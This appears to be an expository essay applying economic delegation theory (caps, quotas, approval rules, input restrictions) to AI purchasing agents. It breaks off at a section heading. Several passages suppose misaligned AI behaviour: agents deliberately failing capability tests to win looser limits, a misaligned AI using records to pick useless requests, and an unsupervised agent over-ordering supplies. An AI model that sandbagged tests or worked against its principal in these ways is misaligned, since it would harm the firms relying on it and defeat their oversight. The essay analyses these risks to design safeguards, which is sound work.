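# When explicit oversight rules increase rather than reduce delegation to AI agents

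## Delegation, authority and kinds of oversight rule

Delegation means letting someone else decide or act on one's behalf. Firms have long delegated to employees and contractors, and they now delegate to AI agents. An AI agent is software, usually running on a large language model, that plans a task and carries it out in several steps with tools such as a web browser or a payment account. Regulators and vendors often argue that explicit limits on these agents lead firms to use them more. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), states a mild form of this claim, that organisations managing the risks properly can adopt agents with "greater confidence". A commercial version comes from Matt Garman, chief executive of the cloud company Amazon Web Services (AWS). Faisal (2026) reported in *AWS re:Invent* that Garman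 named trusting agents with important work as one of three problems holding them back in firms, and announced a service that keeps agents inside limits the customer writes.

### A purchasing agent

*AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously* (Shao, 2026) reports that AWS began opening its marketplace to AI agents in November 2026. A business customer can give an agent a budget, authorise some purchases in advance and choose which ones go to a person. An employee at a 300-person firm that buys its software through such a marketplace might ask an agent to build a company website. The site needs a login page, and many firms get the sign-in service for one from an outside vendor. The agent can find a suitable service, start a free trial and perhaps pay for a month of use.

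The firm in this example is the principal, the party that may hand over a decision, and the software is the agent, the party that may receive it. Economists also call people agents, so "AI agent" is safer when only software is meant. The firm delegates when it lets the agent decide or act, for instance by choosing the sign-in service or paying for it. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, distinguish this from splitting a job into parts, because delegation also passes on authority and responsibility. An agent that lists five vendors for a human buyer does some work for the firm but decides very little.

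*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) separates formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over what happens. Whoever holds formal authority can overrule everyone else, but needs information to use that right well. Matt Yanchyshyn, the AWS vice president who runs the marketplace, told Shao that the product manager who wanted the website may not know which sign-in service to choose. If that manager has to sign off on the agent's choice, the manager holds the formal authority, and the agent, which compared the vendors, holds most of the real authority. Aghion and Tirole describe such a manager as rubber-stamping, which means approving a proposal without knowing enough to judge it. Rubber-stamping can be reasonable, because a manager who knows nothing about sign-in services would probably do worse by picking a different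 one.

Aghion and Tirole use "delegation" only for cases in which the principal gives the agent an irrevocable right to decide. That definition is too narrow for AI agents, because a firm gives them only permission, which it can normally withdraw at any time by closing their accounts.

How much the firm loses by leaving a choice to the agent depends on how far their preferences differ. Economists measure this difference in two ways. Bias is the distance between the action the agent prefers and the one the principal prefers, given the same facts. An AI agent can have a bias without a hidden agenda. Tomašev and colleagues point to designers who give a system an incomplete objective, and a purchasing agent whose instructions stress speed may favour the service that is quickest to set up over the one that is cheapest to renew. Congruence is the share of the principal's best payoff that she gets,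 on average, from the agent's preferred choice. If the best sign-in service would be worth $10,000 to the firm and the agent's preferred services are worth $8,000 on average, congruence is 0.8.

### Mandates, approvals and reviews

"Oversight" is a loose word for several rules that make quite different demands on people.

A mandate is a limit, set in advance, on what the agent may do without asking. The purchasing agent might be allowed to buy any developer tool under $1,000 from a list of vendors, with no contract longer than a month. Someone at the firm has to set these limits before knowing which purchases will come up, in terms that software can check, such as a price or a product category. After that, nobody needs to review individual purchases. The agent has to stop when a purchase falls outside the limits, unless the payment system already blocks it.

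Under an approval rule, a person must accept every action, or every action of a certain kind, before it takes effect. For each request, the agent has to stop, describe what it wants to do and wait, and the person has to be available, read the request and judge the particular vendor and price. Yanchyshyn objected to the wait, because an agent that had already found a sign-in service might not be able to test it until somebody approved the purchase.

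With after-the-fact review, the agent acts first and a person checks later, with power to reverse the action or withdraw the delegation. The agent has to leave a record that the reviewer can follow. The reviewer still needs time and knowledge, although nobody is waiting for an answer. The firm must also be able to undo the action. It can easily cancel a monthly subscription but usually not a three-year contract, and IMDA gives entering into a contract as an example of an action that firms may struggle to reverse.

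Payment engineers have already built the difference between the first two kinds of rule into software. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open technical standard for purchases by AI agents, relies on signed digital records of what the buyer has authorised. An "open" record sets constraints, such as a budget and the permitted means of payment, before anyone knows the final basket. A "closed" record authorises one finalised purchase. The protocol's documents confusingly use the word "mandate" for both, although a closed record that the user has to sign is an approval. The agent can also supply the closed authorisation itself, in which case the user has agreed only to the open record.

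A firm can use all of these rules at once. IMDA describes how Dayos, a Singapore automation company, put an AI agent in charge of its internal IT requests. Dayos first scored every type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. The agent now handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a cross-section of them biweekly. For another 30%, such as updates to the chart of accounts, the agent works out a fix, but an engineer must approve it before anything runs. The agent is not allowed to handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

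An agent can also be subject to rules from several departments. A firm may let an agent buy a tool but still require the IT team to check how the vendor handles company data. Shao cites a June 2026 survey by the review platform G2 in which 39% of business software buyers named IT security reviews as the biggest source of delay after choosing a vendor. Where these reviews are the main source of delay, broad authority to buy from the purchasing department might change little.

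### What counts as more delegation

A rule can change the breadth of delegation (which tasks the firm hands over), the agent's discretion (how much it may decide without asking), and the stakes (how much money or harm depends on its tasks). IMDA similarly distinguishes an agent's "action-space", the range of actions that its tools and permissions allow, from its autonomy in deciding how to reach a goal. Tomašev and colleagues also separate autonomy from the importance of the task and how easily it can be undone.

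Asking only whether a firm "uses agents" would miss most of this. The breadth of problems delegated can by itself determine whether delegation is sensible. According to *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025), delegating every problem to an AI system requires near-perfect alignment, but it can be rational to delegate particular types of problem to a system whose values differ moderately from one's own if its greater knowledge or abilities make up for the difference.

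Invented figures for the 300-person firm show how the measures can give different results. In one quarter the firm makes 100 software purchases: 80 at $200, 15 at $4,000 and 5 at $40,000, for a total of $276,000.

| Arrangement | Purchases the agent handles | Purchases it may settle alone | Spending in the purchases it handles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 100 | 100 | $276,000 |
| A person approves every purchase | 100 | 0 | $276,000 |
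| Agent settles purchases under $1,000; a person approves the rest | 100 | 80 | $276,000 |
| Agent settles purchases under $1,000; staff handle the rest | 80 | 80 | $16,000 |
| No use of the agent | 0 | 0 | $0 |

Suppose the firm stops requiring a person to approve every purchase, and instead lets the agent settle anything under $1,000 while staff handle the rest. The agent now handles fewer purchases and far less money, but it settles 80 purchases alone where before it settled none. Whether this counts as more delegation depends on the measure used. Delegation has clearly increased only when at least one measure rises and none falls. That would happen if the firm then kept the $1,000 limit but let the agent prepare the larger purchases for approval. Both arrangements are commonly called "a $1,000 cap", which is one reason claims about caps are hard to compare.

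The zero in the second row counts permissions, so it measures only formal authority. If the person who approves purchases never knows enough to refuse one, the agent in effect decides all 100.

Stakes should have a separate column because firms seem readiest to delegate small purchases. Bill Fitzgerald, a vice president at the compliance company Vanta, told Shao to expect agents to make more small, high-volume purchases alone, but said that deals of seven figures and up would always involve a person. A firm that divided its purchases this way could report that agents make most of them while people still control nearly all of its spending. Some large companies have delegated more than software subscriptions. According to PYMNTS's trade-press report *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026), Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone run AI negotiators whose supplier deals are binding,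 and firms are still working out how much authority to give such software.

### The starting point

The same rule can raise delegation at one firm and lower it at another, depending on how much each delegated before. One example is a rule that lets the agent settle purchases under $1,000 and leaves the rest to staff.

If a firm's agent acted freely before the rule, the rule lowers every measure in the table. Few firms start with such an agent, but some experiments do. *Why autonomous AI demands a new model of organizational authority*, by Duet, describes a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco where the startup Andon Labs has put AI agents in charge without human oversight. The café's agent ordered large quantities of supplies that did not match the menu it had designed. A cap on orders might well have prevented this by reducing what the agent could decide alone.

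At a second firm, managers are free to use an agent but refuse because they don't trust it. If the rule changes their minds, the agent goes from making no purchases to making 80. Garman's argument assumes customers like these managers. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) models this refusal formally as the "distrust point", where the principal gives the AI no information and acts on what she already knows. Any reliance on the AI is an increase from that point.

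A ban differs from a refusal because the board, the IT department or a regulator imposes it, rather than the person who would use the agent. That body may agree to lift the ban if the agent's use is limited. AWS makes this argument about human staff, saying that a governance team can let employees subscribe to software directly once the marketplace requires a valid purchase order from them. AWS is describing its own product, but the mechanism is plausible. Dayos may do something similar with its AI agent. IMDA reports that, as safeguards improve, the company will reconsider whether limited automation makes sense for some of the requests the agent is not allowed to handle today.

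When a board replaces a ban on purchases by an AI agent with permission to buy up to a cap, any rise in delegation may be due to the permission alone. The cap's effect depends on what would have happened without it. The cap raised delegation if the board would otherwise have kept the ban, or if managers would have left an uncapped agent unused. It lowered delegation if the board would have lifted the ban anyway and managers would then have let the agent buy without limit.

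Whether oversight rules increase delegation also depends on when delegation is measured. Duet recommends that firms keep a written record of each agent's permitted actions, the conditions on them and the oversight assigned to it, starting with tight boundaries and widening them as the agent proves reliable. Firms can also tighten the boundaries again if the agent behaves badly. A firm that did this to an agent that had been acting freely would delegate less in the first month, but a year later it might trust the agent with work it would not have risked before.

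### Earlier work on limited authority

The idea that people grant authority more readily when it has limits is much older than AI agents. In *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship*, Simon (1951) compared sales contracts, in which the parties fix exactly what one will provide to the other, with employment contracts, in which the worker lets the employer choose the task later. An employment contract is useful when nobody yet knows which task will be needed, but the worker accepts it only if the employer's choice stays within an "area of acceptance". Simon asked when the parties would prefer such a contract and what limits they would rationally place on the employer's authority.

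The same logic applies to a purchasing agent, since in both cases one party lets another choose on condition that the choice stays inside a set. The firm with an AI agent is in the worker's position, because it sets limits on the agent's choices as the worker does on the boss's. An open record in AP2 resembles the employment contract, and a closed one resembles the sale.

AI agents also have something like an area of acceptance, but a very wide one. Tomašev and colleagues use the term "zone of indifference" for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without critical thought, and argue that a current AI system will comply with nearly anything that its safety training and system instructions do not block. A restaurant employee might question an order for supplies that no dish on the menu needs. A firm cannot count on an AI agent to do so, so it has to rely more on explicit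 rules.

Bengt Holmström later studied how much discretion a principal should allow an agent who knows more than she does, and Aghion and Tirole examined what happens to a right to overrule when the person holding it lacks information. People who think about rules for AI agents now disagree in similar ways. Some think limits encourage delegation, because a principal who has ruled out the worst actions risks less by leaving the rest to the agent. Others think human approval leaves the agent in effective control, because the person approving knows less than the agent and ends up accepting what it proposes. A third group thinks oversight discourages delegation, because monitoring and checking cost money. Tomašev and colleagues point out that for high-consequence tasks, these costs can make a human the cheaper choice.

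## The case that limits encourage delegation when the agent's bias is known

Bengt Holmström set out his delegation problem in his doctoral thesis in the late 1970s and in *On The Theory of Delegation* (1984). Only the agent observes the state, meaning the facts that determine which action is best. The principal cannot pay the agent according to results, but she can choose in advance which actions to allow. Once the agent has observed the state, it picks the allowed action it likes best.

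A principal who allows only one action has in effect decided for herself, one who allows every action leaves the agent free, and anything in between is a mandate. In their reading list *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (2025), Hajiaghayi and Shin summarise one of Holmström's main results, that the principal should give more discretion to an agent whose preferences are closer to hers. The claim that limits encourage delegation also requires cases in which she would keep the decision if her only alternative were to give it away entirely.

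### Why the best limit is often a cap

Suppose the 300-person firm needs a sign-in service, and the right amount to spend on it is between nothing and $10,000 a year. The AI agent has compared the vendors and knows the right amount, while the firm knows only the range. The agent's bias towards quick set-up makes it prefer a plan that costs $2,000 more than the right amount.

An agent with no spending limit overspends by $2,000 every time, so whenever the right amount is above $8,000, it buys a plan costing more than $10,000, which the firm would never want. A $10,000 cap prevents those purchases without ruling out anything useful. Alonso and Matouschek (2004), in *Relational Delegation*, use this argument to show that complete delegation is never best for a principal who can set a cap. They had investment budgets in mind, where many firms let division managers decide on projects up to a certain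 size and leave larger ones to their superiors.

The firm can do even better with a lower cap, but one that is too low will stop the agent from buying a large plan when the firm needs it. The best cap equals the average of the right amounts in the cases where the cap restricts the agent. An $8,000 cap restricts the agent whenever the right amount is above $6,000. If every amount is equally likely, the average in those cases is $8,000, so $8,000 is the best cap.

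Other kinds of limit do worse here. A minimum spend would push the agent to overspend even more. Banning plans between $4,000 and $6,000 would make the agent round some purchases down and others up. These changes would cancel out, so the agent would still overspend by $2,000 on average, and its purchases would fit the firm's needs less closely.

That cancelling depends on all amounts being equally likely. Alonso and Matouschek give a more general condition. Let F(s) be the probability that the state is below s, f(s) the density at s, and b the agent's bias. If F(s) + b·f(s) rises throughout the range, a cap is the best limit. If it falls throughout, as it can when the bias is large and small needs are much more common than large ones, the principal should keep the decision. For small biases, a cap is best for almost all common distributions. *Optimal delegation* (2008), by the same economists,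 shows that the best set of actions is a single unbroken range if the two sides' preferences are sufficiently aligned.

The cap should fall as the bias grows. An agent that wants to overspend by $4,000 hits any given cap at lower levels of need than one that wants to overspend by $1,000. The right amount to spend in the cases where it hits the cap is therefore lower on average, so the best cap is also lower, at $6,000 for the first agent and $9,000 for the second.

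### The standard case

Economists usually work with a version in which the state s is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The principal's loss from an action y is (y − s)², so she wants y to equal s, and doubling the error quadruples her loss. The agent's loss is (y − s − b)², so it prefers y to be b higher than she does. In the sign-in example, 1 stands for $10,000, so a bias of $2,000 is b = 0.2.

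If the principal decides alone, her best choice is 0.5, and her average loss is the variance of the state, 1/12 (about 0.083). If she delegates without limits, the agent chooses s + b and she loses b² every time.

With a cap c, the agent chooses s + b when s is below c − b, and c otherwise. The best cap equals the average state above c − b, which is (1 + c − b)/2, so c = 1 − b. The agent therefore gets its preferred action when s is below 1 − 2b. The principal loses b² in each of these cases, which adds b²(1 − 2b) to her average loss. In the remaining cases the agent chooses 1 − b and the state lies within b of it on either side, which adds 2b³/3. Her total average loss is b² − 4b³/3.

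| Bias b | Loss deciding alone | Loss delegating freely | Loss with the best cap | Best cap | Share of cases in which the cap binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.9 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.040 | 0.029 | 0.8 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 | 0.7 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.075 | 0.6 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.5 | 100% |

### When the cap creates delegation

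Free delegation beats deciding alone when b² is less than 1/12, or b is below about 0.289. In this range the principal would delegate even without a cap. A cap makes her better off, but it reduces the agent's discretion and does not broaden delegation.

When the agent's bias is between 0.289 and 0.5, the principal would rather decide alone than let the agent act freely, but she prefers delegating with a cap to either. In this range, she delegates only because she can set a limit. When the bias reaches 0.5, the best cap has fallen to 0.5, the action she would have chosen by herself, and beyond that point she gains nothing from delegating.

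However, a cap that leads the firm to delegate still leaves the agent fairly little discretion. The cap binds in a share 2b of cases, which is at least 58% throughout this range. At b = 0.4, the agent buys a $6,000 plan in four cases out of five and chooses something between $4,000 and $6,000 in the fifth. The firm's gain at this bias is also small. Its typical error, measured by the square root of the average loss, falls only from about $2,890 when the firm decides alone to about $2,730 with the capped agent. The gain is much larger near the bottom of the range. At b = 0.3, the cap cuts the average loss from 0.083 to 0.054.

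Caps could lead a firm with many kinds of task to delegate more of them while reducing the share of decisions that the agent makes exactly as it wants. Suppose the tasks are equally frequent and have biases spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. Without caps, the firm delegates the 58% of tasks with a bias below 0.289, and the agent takes its preferred action on all of them. With the best cap on each task, the firm delegates every task, but the agent takes its preferred action in only 50% of all cases.

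### Asking for advice instead

A principal who wants to keep a decision can ask the agent for a recommendation. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found that the principal does better to delegate than to ask, unless the conflict of interest is large relative to her uncertainty.

Advice performs poorly because the agent has a reason to exaggerate. Alonso and Matouschek restate a 1982 model by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel in which the principal hears the agent's report and then does what she thinks best. If she took precise reports at face value, an agent with a bias of $2,000 would add $2,000 to each one. The most it can credibly tell her is whether the right amount is above or below $1,000. She then spends $500 or $5,500, the average right amount in each range. When the right amount is exactly $1,000, the agent would like to spend $3,000, which is equally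 far from both figures, so it has no reason to misreport when the right amount is higher or lower.

At this bias of 0.2, the principal's average loss is 0.083 if she decides alone, 0.061 with advice, 0.040 with free delegation and 0.029 with the best cap. Most of the benefit comes from letting the agent act on what it knows, and the cap adds a smaller improvement.

Asking the agent for advice also doesn't change the threshold of 0.289. The agent can credibly tell the principal something only if its bias b is below 0.25, and at all such biases she does better with free delegation than with advice. At larger biases she learns nothing from asking, so a principal facing an agent with a bias of 0.4 can't use advice as a substitute for a cap.

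Capped delegation requires some restraint from the principal. If the agent buys a $5,000 plan below the cap, a principal who knows its bias can work out that the right amount was $3,000, and she will want to cut the purchase. She isn't tempted to change a purchase made at the cap itself, because the cap is already her best guess in those cases. But if the agent expects cuts, it will ask for more, and its requests will tell her no more than vague advice would. Alonso and Matouschek therefore treat delegation as a promise not to overrule, which the principal keeps because she will need the agent's information again. If she cares too little about the future to keep it, the best she can do is let the agent choose from a few fixed options.

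Dessein likewise found that keeping a veto usually leaves the principal worse off, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. That finding concerns approval rules more than mandates, so evidence in favour of caps doesn't automatically apply to rules that require a person to approve each purchase.

### Choosing between a few options

Delegation under a cap is limited partly because the right amount is assumed to fall anywhere in the range. Software plans often come in only a few sizes. Suppose the firm needs either no paid plan or the full $10,000 plan, with equal probability, and the agent again wants to overspend by $4,000. Without limits, it would buy a $4,000 plan when the firm needs none. If the firm allows only the free tier and the $10,000 plan, the agent will choose the free tier in that case, because $4,000 is closer to zero than to $10,000. It will also choose the full plan when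 the firm needs it, so the firm gets the right plan in both cases despite the agent's substantial bias.

In this example, the firm's loss from deciding alone is 0.25, so it would delegate without limits only if the agent's bias, b, were below 0.5. The two-item list keeps the loss at zero up to that point. For larger biases, the firm can raise both permitted amounts and still do better than deciding alone until b reaches 1. The agent makes a real choice every time, so a limit can create substantial delegation.

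*Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) covers the general case of any number of equally likely, evenly spaced states. Anesi and Seidmann found that the best list has gaps between the permitted actions, and that the agent almost never gets the action it would most like. As the number of states grows, the list approaches the unbroken range in Holmström's model. To write such a list, the principal has to know which needs are possible. She may well know this for a routine purchase like user licences, but probably not for a new kind of product.

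Purchases also differ in more than size. In *Simple Delegated Choice*, Khodabakhsh, Pountourakis and Taggart (2024) consider a firm that lets a specialist choose between brands of equipment. The specialist can see the quality of each brand and doesn't pay for it, so the bias towards a brand equals its price. Finding the best list of permitted brands is computationally hard, but they proved that a simple budget, which permits every brand up to some price, gives the firm at least a third of what the best list would. This guarantee is weak because a third could be less than the firm would get by picking one brand itself, and it holds only if the brands' values are independent of each other. Rival sign-in services are unlikely to meet that condition, because a firm with unusual security needs would find many of them unsuitable for the same reason.

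In another example, no list of permitted options helps. There are ten options, each with a one in ten chance of being good, and the agent's preferences between them are so strong that it ignores quality. It always takes the permitted option it likes most, which is good 10% of the time, the same rate the firm would get by choosing at random. An unbiased expert would find a good option about 65% of the time.

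### Limits that make the agent find out more

In Holmström's model, the agent already knows the state. If the agent has to spend effort to learn it, the firm may want limits for a different reason. Szalay (2005), in *The Economics of Clear Advice and Extreme Options*, showed that a principal can gain by forbidding moderate choices, even when the principal and agent want exactly the same thing.

His example has three states and three actions, which could stand for small, medium and large plans. The firm needs a small plan with probability 3/8, a medium one with probability 1/4 and a large one with probability 3/8. The firm and the agent each lose 4 if the plan is one size wrong and 16 if it is two sizes wrong. The agent can discover the right size, but it alone bears the cost.

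An agent that doesn't check will choose the medium plan, with an average loss of 3. Checking removes that loss, so the agent will check only if the effort is equivalent to a loss of less than 3. If the firm bans the medium plan, an agent that doesn't check has to guess between small and large, and its average loss rises to 7. An agent that checks loses 4 in the quarter of cases where medium would have been right, an average of 1. Checking now saves 6, so the agent will accept up to twice as much effort to do it.

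If checking costs between 3 and 6, the ban reduces the firm's average loss from 3 to 1. If checking costs less than 3, the agent would have checked anyway, and the ban raises the firm's average loss by 1. If checking costs more than 6, the agent still won't check, and the firm's average loss rises from 3 to 7. A firm that uses this kind of limit therefore needs a fairly good idea of how much checking costs. Szalay gives the example of judges, who may have to convict or acquit when the evidence would favour something in between.

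*Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2024) combines costly research with a biased agent. The agent's effort determines the probability, e, that it learns the state. If it learns nothing, it chooses 0.5 + b, so the average loss under free delegation is b² + (1 − e)/12. If research succeeds half the time, the principal will delegate freely only when b is below 0.204, compared with 0.289 for a fully informed agent. With the best limits, she still gains from delegating at any bias below 0.5, so costly research widens the range of biases at which she delegates only with limits.

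The best limits also take a different form. Ball and Gao show that, in the standard case with a bias of up to 0.25, the principal should combine a cap with a ban on actions close to the one an uninformed agent would prefer. For a bias of $1,000, that action is a $6,000 plan, so the firm might ban plans between $5,000 and $7,000. An agent whose research has failed then chooses $5,000, the firm's own best guess. The cap should be higher than for an informed agent, because the chance to buy a large plan when the firm needs one gives the agent a reason to do the research.

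For some research costs, the principal even prefers a slightly biased agent to an unbiased one. If both would fall back on the same action, she can't ban it without hurting herself. A small bias separates the two fallbacks, so she can ban the agent's and keep her own. The effect is modest, as the most useful bias in Ball and Gao's calculations never exceeds about 0.045.

An agent's effort can also change the state. In *Delegation with Endogenous States* (2024), Gerardi, Maestri and Monzon describe a chief executive who asks a manager to open a new branch. If the manager can attract more customers by working harder, the chief executive may set a minimum number of staff, because a large branch with few customers would be an obvious failure. The two agree on how many staff any given number of customers requires, so bias is not the reason for the minimum.

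An AI agent's training or instructions may reward it for finishing quickly or using little computing power, which would have an effect similar to tiredness in a person. The firm also has simpler remedies than a gap in the permitted actions, such as telling the agent to compare at least five vendors and then checking the record of its searches. Szalay's kind of limit would be most useful where that record can't show whether the agent did the research properly. It also works only on an agent that weighs the risk of a bad choice against the effort of avoiding one, and a language model may not behave that way.

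### How well the assumptions fit an AI agent

The thresholds of 0.289 and 0.5 are shares of the range over which the principal is uncertain, and that range is wide in the sign-in example because the firm knows almost nothing about the right amount to spend. If the product manager already knows that the right figure is between $4,000 and $6,000, the range is a fifth as wide, and so the thresholds in dollars are a fifth as large. Free delegation is then worthwhile only if the bias is below about $580, and capped delegation only if it is below $1,000. Caps are therefore most likely to lead to delegation in areas where the firm has little expertise.

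The agent must also know more than the firm about what matters for the decision. A purchasing agent can compare far more vendors than a busy manager, but it may not know how many employees will use the service or that another department has already bought one. If the agent lacks such facts, the firm should expect results closer to those for an agent whose research sometimes fails.

Spending caps fit the assumption of enforceable limits better than most rules do, because a payment system can refuse any purchase above the cap regardless of the agent's bias. Limits on vaguer qualities, such as vendor reliability, are harder to enforce. A cap also doesn't limit biases unrelated to price, such as a bias towards vendors with weak security.

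The assumption of a known bias is the hardest to defend. A firm could estimate the bias by having staff thoroughly research a sample of purchases and comparing their choices with the agent's. But once it knows that the agent overspends by $2,000, it can try instructing the agent to spend $2,000 less. Holmström's principal needs limits because a human manager who wants a bigger budget might ignore that instruction, but an AI agent may well follow it. Firms can therefore correct some of the biases they know about, and the remaining ones are more likely to be biases that nobody has measured or that change when the developer updates the model.

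A firm that misjudges the agent's bias can do worse by delegating than by deciding alone, which gives an average loss of 0.083. Suppose the firm believes the agent overspends by $1,000 and sets the cap at $9,000. If the agent actually overspends by $3,000, the average loss is 0.063, so delegating is still better. If it overspends by $4,000, the loss is 0.102 and the firm would have done better without the agent. The firm can also be wrong about the direction of the bias. A $6,000 cap is right for an agent that overspends by $4,000, but it never affects one that underspends by the same amount, and delegating to that agent gives an average loss of 0.117. A principal who doesn't know the agent's bias therefore needs a different argument for delegating with limits.

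## The case that limits encourage delegation when the agent's aims are unknown

A firm may know that its agent tends to overspend but not by how much. Or it may have no idea whether the agent is working in its interest. Limits can lead the firm to delegate in both situations, for different reasons.

### When only the size of the bias is unknown

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) considers a principal who knows that the agent is biased toward higher actions than she prefers and can put probabilities on the size of the bias. The right action is again equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The best limit is still a single cap, equal to 1 minus the square root of the average squared bias, provided no possible bias exceeds the cap.

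Suppose the firm buying a sign-in service thinks its agent is equally likely to overspend by $1,000 or $5,000. The average squared bias is 0.13, so the best cap is about $6,400. Without a cap, delegating gives an average loss of 0.13, compared with 0.083 if the firm decides alone, so the firm won't delegate. With the cap, the loss from delegating falls to about 0.057 and delegating becomes worthwhile. If the firm knew the bias was exactly $3,000, the average of the two figures, the best cap would give a loss of 0.054, so not knowing the bias adds only about 0.003 to the loss.

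The firm gains nothing by asking the agent how biased it is, because an agent with a large bias would claim a small one to get a looser cap. Capability tests may not help for a similar reason. Bergemann and colleagues assume that a capable agent can fail a test on purpose, while a less capable one can't fake a pass. If more capable agents are less biased, the firm can safely give a looser cap to those that pass, and it does as well as if it knew each agent's bias. If more capable agents are more biased, they would fail on purpose to get the looser cap meant for less capable agents, so the firm can do no better than setting the same cap for every agent.

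These results require the principal to know the direction of the bias and to have probabilities for its size. A firm that has just bought access to a new model may have neither.

### Weighing the best case against the worst

Fudenberg and Liang assume much less. In their model, the AI wants either exactly what the principal wants or the exact opposite, and she doesn't assign probabilities to these two possibilities. She also doesn't know how the AI's data relate to the outcomes she cares about. She therefore judges each arrangement by its best-case and worst-case payoffs, putting a weight between 0 and 1 on the worst case and the rest on the best case.

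Their main example is a medical treatment that helps some patients and harms others. Treating a patient who benefits is worth +1, treating one who doesn't is worth −1, and not treating is worth 0. The patients belong to groups, such as age bands. The principal knows what share of each group would benefit, but not which patients.

A firm that receives staff requests for paid software upgrades faces a similar problem. Suppose 40 in every 100 requests are worth granting. Each worthwhile upgrade earns the firm $1,000, and each useless one costs it $1,000. Granting all 100 would lose $20,000, so a firm that can't tell the requests apart should refuse them all. Refusing them all corresponds to the distrust point, where the payoff is zero whatever the AI's aims are.

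If the firm uses the AI, it can fix in advance how many requests the AI grants and let the AI choose which ones. Fudenberg and Liang chose this kind of limit because a firm can easily count the approvals even if it can't judge any of them. Suppose the firm sets a quota of 40 and lets the AI see any records it likes. In the best case, the AI grants the 40 worthwhile requests and the firm gains $40,000, or 0.4 per request in units of $1,000. In the worst case, the AI uses the same records to pick 40 useless ones, and the firm loses 0.4 per request. A firm that puts a weight of 0.6 on the worst case values this at 0.6 × (−0.4) + 0.4 × 0.4 = −0.08, so it would rather refuse every upgrade.

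A principal who objects to a large quota would also object to a small one, such as a pilot project. If the AI may grant only four requests instead of 40, the possible gain and the possible loss both shrink to a tenth, and the weighted total is still negative. On a graph of best-case against worst-case payoffs, the quotas from 0 to 40 form a straight line from the distrust point to what Fudenberg and Liang call the reliance point. Along this line, every extra dollar of possible gain adds a dollar of possible loss. A principal who puts a weight above 0.5 on the worst case therefore stays at the distrust point, and one who puts a lower weight on it chooses the reliance point.

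### Limiting what the AI can learn

The firm can improve this trade-off by restricting the AI's information. Fudenberg and Liang describe such restrictions as bounds on how far any input can move the probability of success. A principal might ban some inputs or make them less precise. For the upgrades, the firm could tell the AI which teams have reached the limits of their current plans, but not which projects it is about to cancel.

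Suppose these restrictions ensure that no input can push the probability that a request is worthwhile below 0.2, although an input can still show that a request is certainly worthwhile. At best, the AI can then sort the 100 requests into 25 that are all worthwhile and 75 that include 15 worthwhile ones. The quota should now be 25. In general, if p is the group's success rate and l and u are the lower and upper bounds on the probability, the quota as a share of requests is (p − l)/(u − l), which here is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25.

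An aligned AI grants the 25 requests that are certain to be worthwhile, for a gain of 0.25 per request. A misaligned AI grants 25 from the other pile, a fifth of which are worthwhile, so the firm gets 5 good upgrades and 20 useless ones, a loss of 0.15 per request. Fudenberg and Liang's formulas give the same figures. The best case is the quota times (2u − 1), or 0.25 × 1. For a quota of up to half the group, the worst case is the quota times (2l − 1), or 0.25 × (−0.6). With a weight of 0.6 on the misaligned case, the total is 0.6 × (−0.15) + 0.4 × 0.25 = +0.01, so the firm that refused an AI with full information accepts one with less information.

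The best lower bound at this weight is 1 − √((1 − p)/(2 × 0.6)), or about 0.293.

| Arrangement | Requests granted out of 100 | Best case | Worst case | Value at weight 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm refuses every request | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No limits on the AI | 40 (best case) or 60 (worst case) | +0.40 | −0.60 | −0.20 |
| Quota only | 40 | +0.40 | −0.40 | −0.08 |
| Quota and a lower bound of 0.2 | 25 | +0.25 | −0.15 | +0.01 |
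| Quota and the best lower bound | 15 | +0.15 | −0.06 | +0.02 |

The restriction makes an aligned AI less useful, since it now finds only 25 of the 40 worthwhile requests. It hampers a misaligned AI more, cutting the possible loss by 0.25 but the possible gain by only 0.15. Fudenberg and Liang show that the best restrictions are always one-sided in this way. When most cases in a group would fail, the principal should never limit evidence of success, because an aligned AI needs it to find the few good cases. She may want to limit evidence of failure, which a misaligned AI could use to find the worst ones. When most cases would succeed, the advice is reversed, because she approves everything by default and the AI looks for the exceptions.

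With the same payoffs, a success rate of 0.4 and no limits, a principal uses the AI only if her weight on the worst case is below 0.4. A quota raises this threshold to 0.5, and adding the best input restriction raises it to 0.83. A principal with a weight between 0.4 and 0.83 therefore delegates only because she can set limits. If her weight is between 0.3 and 0.4, she would have delegated anyway, and the input restriction only reduces what the AI does. Below 0.3, she is better off without an input restriction.

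Restricting inputs without a quota would discourage delegation here. With the lower bound of 0.2, a misaligned AI would grant all 75 requests in the poor pile, for a loss of 0.45. The principal would then use the AI only if her weight were below 0.36, a stricter condition than with no limits.

These weights imply a lot of caution. In this model, a firm that cared only about average results and saw a 5% chance of the worst outcome would use a weight of 0.05 and hand over the upgrade requests without limits. The argument is more convincing for a principal who can't put a probability on misalignment or couldn't survive the worst outcome.

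She could also ask the AI how likely each request is to be worthwhile, and grant those it rates at least 50% likely. Fudenberg and Liang show that this never beats a quota, because a misaligned AI could then affect how many requests she grants as well as which ones. Dworczak and Smolin (2026), in *Robust Trust*, study an adviser who is honest with a known probability and might otherwise say anything. To protect herself against the worst case, the person deciding should take the advice at face value only within a "trust region". If the advice would move her beliefs outside this region, she should move them only as far as its edge. She still makes the decision, but the trust region limits the adviser's influence much as a mandate limits an agent's actions.

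### Which decisions to hand over

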